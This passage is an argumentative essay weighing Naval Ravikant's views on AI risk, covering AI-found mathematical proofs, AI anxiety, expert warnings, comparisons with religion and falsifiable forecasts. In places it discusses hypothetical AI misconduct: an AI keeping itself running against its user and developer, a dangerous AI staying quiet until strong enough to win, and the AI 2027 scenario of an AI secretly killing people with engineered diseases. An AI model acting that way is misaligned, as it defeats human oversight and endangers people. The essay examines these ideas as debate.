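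The invariant subspace problem is a cleaner test. It concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. The question is whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some closed part of the space, larger than a single point but smaller than the whole, into itself. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic posted a five-page paper on 2 December, signed by its model Claude. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

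Blind guessing could not have produced this five-page paper. A text of that length has roughly 15,000 characters, and even with only 30 symbols, the number of possible texts has more than 22,000 digits. Decades of expert work also did not make the answer foreseeable in any practical sense. If a proof counted as foreseeable because it follows in principle from existing axioms, no human mathematician would ever have been creative either. The paper therefore seems to meet Ravikant's own definition of creativity, which in February he did not think any AI met.

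*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong analysis by djbinder, found no support for the idea that AI is good only at finding odd examples, even though both results show that something can go wrong. By djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

None of this settles Ravikant's claim about scientific theories. In both cases people had already stated the problem precisely and a computer could check whether a proposed proof was correct, but neither is true of a new theory. When Einstein proposed that gravity is a curving of space and time, no list of open problems contained the question in that form, and the observations available in 1915 did not logically imply the answer. Checking his derivation could not confirm the theory either. Astronomers had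 to use the 1919 eclipse to measure whether the sun bent starlight by the amount he had predicted. An AI that excels at proofs might be poor at deciding which new concepts are worth having, and it would still have to wait for observations and experiments, so Ravikant may well be right about this for some time.

But he would need a further argument to show that it makes people safe. Robert Oppenheimer's team at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb from physics that was mostly known when they started, and the biological weapons that Ravikant fears would not require a new theory of life. An AI that could only apply existing science, but faster and more thoroughly than any human team, could still do a great deal of harm.

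## His explanation of AI fear, and the comparison with religion

At the end of the February 2026 episode of the Naval Podcast, Ravikant said that a lot of people have "AI anxiety" because they don't know what the technology is or how it works. He describes anxiety as a vague fear that things will go badly, which makes people feel they must act without knowing what to do. His remedy is to learn about AI by using it and studying how it works, just as someone new to cars should look under the bonnet as well as drive. He says people who do this will find out what AI can do, where to trust it and where to be suspicious, and will be better able to judge whether it is about to become Skynet, the military network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

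This is good advice for many of the people he had in mind. Earlier in the episode, he said most people hate technology because they press the wrong button and lose their data or look like idiots. Someone who has heard that chatbots know everything will probably feel calmer after watching one make up a train timetable. Ravikant said that learning how AI works helps a person decide whether to worry about Skynet. He did not say it rules Skynet out, though he clearly expects most people to come away reassured.

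The July 2026 episode, *Live in the Future*, also has a chapter called "Everyone has AI Anxiety". Summify's summary describes the anxiety as excitement about progress mixed with fear of displacement, again without identifying the speakers. If everyone has AI anxiety, ignorance cannot fully explain it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A16z's Ben Horowitz sees 'AI anxiety' consuming Silicon Valley founders* that the investor sees it among founders too. Founders know more about AI than most people, and learning more may well make them more anxious, since they can see how quickly a rival could copy their product.

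### Experts who are afraid

Ignorance explains the fear that AI will kill everyone much less well. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. The heads of the AI companies signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both spent decades developing the neural networks on which current AI runs. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. He said he used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. He had long understood the technology and became afraid of it only when he saw how well it worked.

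People inside the AI companies gave similar warnings in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) quotes Coxon's warning of "a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. About a week after Coxon's post, a Google DeepMind employee also left, warning that AI may kill everyone. By then President Trump was making staged calls to technology conferences to calm such fears, according to *AI's "No Fate" Future* (Siegler, 2026). The Axios report on worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic followed in November. No post by Ravikant in this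 dispute has been found, nor has a direct reply to his remarks on anxiety.

The number of worried experts is weaker evidence than it looks. People who already feared AI were more likely to go into safety research, so in many cases the fear may have come before the knowledge. This problem does not apply to Hinton, who changed his mind. Other experts are not afraid at all. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement and has dismissed the extinction argument for years. In October 2026, after several incidents with rogue AI agents, Jerry Kaplan, another veteran of the field, told Lehmann (2026) that he still thought the doomers were wrong, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. So knowledge of the field does not reliably remove or cause the fear.

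Ravikant's own description of how AI is trained suggests why. Ordinary programmers specify every step a computer takes, he said in February, but people who train an AI pour data into a structure they have designed, "almost like a giant pachinko machine", after the Japanese game in which balls bounce down through a field of pins. The system then searches for a program that could produce more data of the same kind, and it could find many different ones. This is close to what Soares means when he calls AIs grown. Someone who studies the training process learns how the developers searched, but may still have little idea what program they found, and that program is what worries people who fear extinction.

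### What the cause of a fear can show

Even if Ravikant were right and every worried person had picked up the fear from films and headlines, AI could still be dangerous. A man may worry about a mole only because his father died of skin cancer, but his doctor still has to examine the mole. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

Explanations of this kind were common in the autumn dispute. Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) responds directly to some of Coxon's statements and explains why people "get sucked into the AI extinction narrative". Kohout traces the warnings to ideologies that pervade the technology world. The critic Paris Marx thinks apocalypse stories serve to hype the companies' products, though Wennerberg, who quotes Marx, believes the researchers are sincere. All three could be right about why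 people believe or spread these warnings and still be wrong about the danger.

The cause of a belief matters to someone who has no other evidence and is relying on the believer's judgement. That listener should consider how likely the believer would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger. Suppose the listener puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. A group whose whole purpose is to warn about AI then publishes a warning, which it would have done with 95% probability if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. The listener should raise the estimate to about 10.5%. If the warning comes instead from an engineer who would have spoken up with 50% probability if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, the estimate should rise to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a resignation from a well-paid job deserves more attention than another press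 release. The same discount applies to reassurance from an investor who would have been optimistic anyway.

A speaker's motives matter much less once the listener can examine the reasons for a claim. The quality of Soares's argument about the coffee robot, for example, doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Is doom too easy to imagine?

Ravikant gave a second explanation in the May 2026 episode of Naval. He said doom is easier to imagine than progress because "optimism requires creativity". Anyone can see how an existing job might disappear, but predicting the job that comes next is very hard. Nobody 200 years ago, when most people worked on farms, could have imagined a tenth of today's jobs, he argued. He had made the general point five years earlier in the episode *It's Easy to Extrapolate How Things Will Get Worse* (Naval, 2021).

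He is right that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. The AI Futures Project's website *AI 2027* describes a future in which an AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and triggers them with a chemical spray, after which drones hunt down the survivors. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, since all the details have to come true. But the main claim, that people could lose control of a much more capable AI, doesn't depend on the spray or the drones, so finding the story silly doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

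Ravikant also cited past predictions, saying that in every decade of his life people had expected an environmental catastrophe or a war to end the world. People can only ever count failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, and their record is mixed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They were right. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the layer has been recovering.

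The ozone case also counts against the last thing Ravikant said on the subject. He conceded that people who keep saying "Doom, doom, doom" might be right, but said they are not helping and nobody would want to share a foxhole with them. He thinks people have to be "irrationally optimistic" because there is no other way out. That may be true of a start-up, where most attempts fail and somebody has to try anyway, but a soldier in a foxhole has good reason to want a companion who warns of danger. Ravikant's complaint is fair against people who predict disaster and propose nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on building superintelligence. Disagreement over that ban is about whether it would work and what its drawbacks would be, and has little to do with pessimism.

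### The comparison with religion

No post or remark has turned up in which Ravikant calls the extinction argument a religion or a doomsday cult, as many of its opponents do. The closest is a passage in the February episode where he describes people who mistake a chatbot for a person, find it so knowledgeable that they wonder, "Am I talking to God?", and start asking it what to do. He said nothing there about people who expect AI to end the world.

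Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, did compare AI fear to religion, in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that belief in superintelligence lets people who reject God imagine building something with the same attributes. This AI would know everything and be able to do anything. It would be a benevolent god if its makers programmed it correctly and a devil if they did not. He also pointed to the urgent mission to save the world and the need for donations.

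Cegłowski offered more than the comparison with religion. He first objected to the argument itself, saying, for example, that a very intelligent being might have complicated motives or simply be lazy. He also defended judging the idea from the outside. He argued that if people in robes come to the door with a clever argument for joining their commune, a sensible person may turn them down without being able to refute it, because the robes and the commune are evidence too.

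This is a reasonable rule for someone with no time or expertise, since a person who accepted every argument they could not immediately answer would soon lose all their money. Ryan Briggs gave a historical version of it in *The AI Messiah*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he argued that people have expected a saviour or an apocalypse many times before and have been wrong.

The rule gives different answers depending on which earlier cases one counts. The extinction argument can be classed as a prophecy, like that of William Miller, an American farmer and preacher whose followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, or as a forecast about technology, like *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying cities. Wells's idea was wild and strongly resembled the Last Judgement, but it came true 31 years later. Anyone can also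 watch AI systems become more capable and test how they behave, whereas Miller's followers could not observe the Second Coming in stages. The resemblance to religion is a good reason to demand evidence from people like Soares before giving them money or power, but one still has to examine the evidence they offer.

### Whose predictions could fail?

Miller at least named a date. Ravikant's demand for risky predictions that could turn out false is worth applying to both sides.

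Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil co-founded to automate work, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares in a November 2025 essay titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint is that misbehaviour by current AIs confirms their theory, while good behaviour doesn't count against it because the AIs may only be behaving well for now. A defender could compare Soares to an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under 100 tonnes. Years of ten-tonne lorries crossing safely would not refute the engineer, and nobody should want to run the full test. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a competent engineer can also say what cracks should appear at 50 tonnes. Soares should state in advance what the equivalent signs would be for AI.

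Some of the people who worry have made predictions like this. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects an AI that matches the abilities of an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027, Wennerberg reports. That prediction is narrow and will soon be easy to check, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will lose control of AI. In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of side effects such as a major war. Somebody could check this forecast whether or not it comes true, since it includes disasters that most people would survive.

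A quiet year would still not refute Shlegeris, because he thinks a quiet year is more likely than not. Someone who initially found his 20% and a sceptic's estimate of almost zero equally credible should then favour the sceptic by 5 to 4. If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every year and nothing happened for ten years, the odds would be about 9 to 1 against him.

Sceptics have made forecasts too, and some have failed badly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, collects several by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). In 2022, language models could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the question easily. In 2023, Pinker noted that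 AIs could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that progress will level off some day, but that nobody has a good argument for why it would do so just below the human level.

The letter replies to Pinker and does not address Ravikant, but this part of it fits what Ravikant said in 2021, when he called theories of imminent AGI "a naïve extrapolation of computational power". Extrapolation was a much better guide to the next five years than Ravikant's doubts were. Pinker's failed forecasts show little about whether capable AIs will have dangerous goals, and a person could have been wrong about the trophies and still be right that AI will not kill anyone. Pinker (2026) continued the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that distinguishes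 AI safety from AI doom.

Ravikant rarely meets his own standard. He gave no date or measure for his February forecast about AIs in contests such as stock trading, and said he did not want to get too far into "making prophecies and predictions". His riskiest prediction about AI is probably the one he gave Rogan, that an AI able to program as well as people would end the human species. So far, that prediction has been wrong.

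Ravikant could easily make a better prediction. If AIs have no desires of their own and the market keeps them obedient, he should be willing to predict, for example, that by the end of 2028 no AI will have kept itself running for a month against the wishes of both its user and its developer. Soares might decline to bet on that date, since he could expect a dangerous AI to stay quiet until it was strong enough to win. But if an AI did keep itself running in this way, Ravikant would have to give up much of his case.
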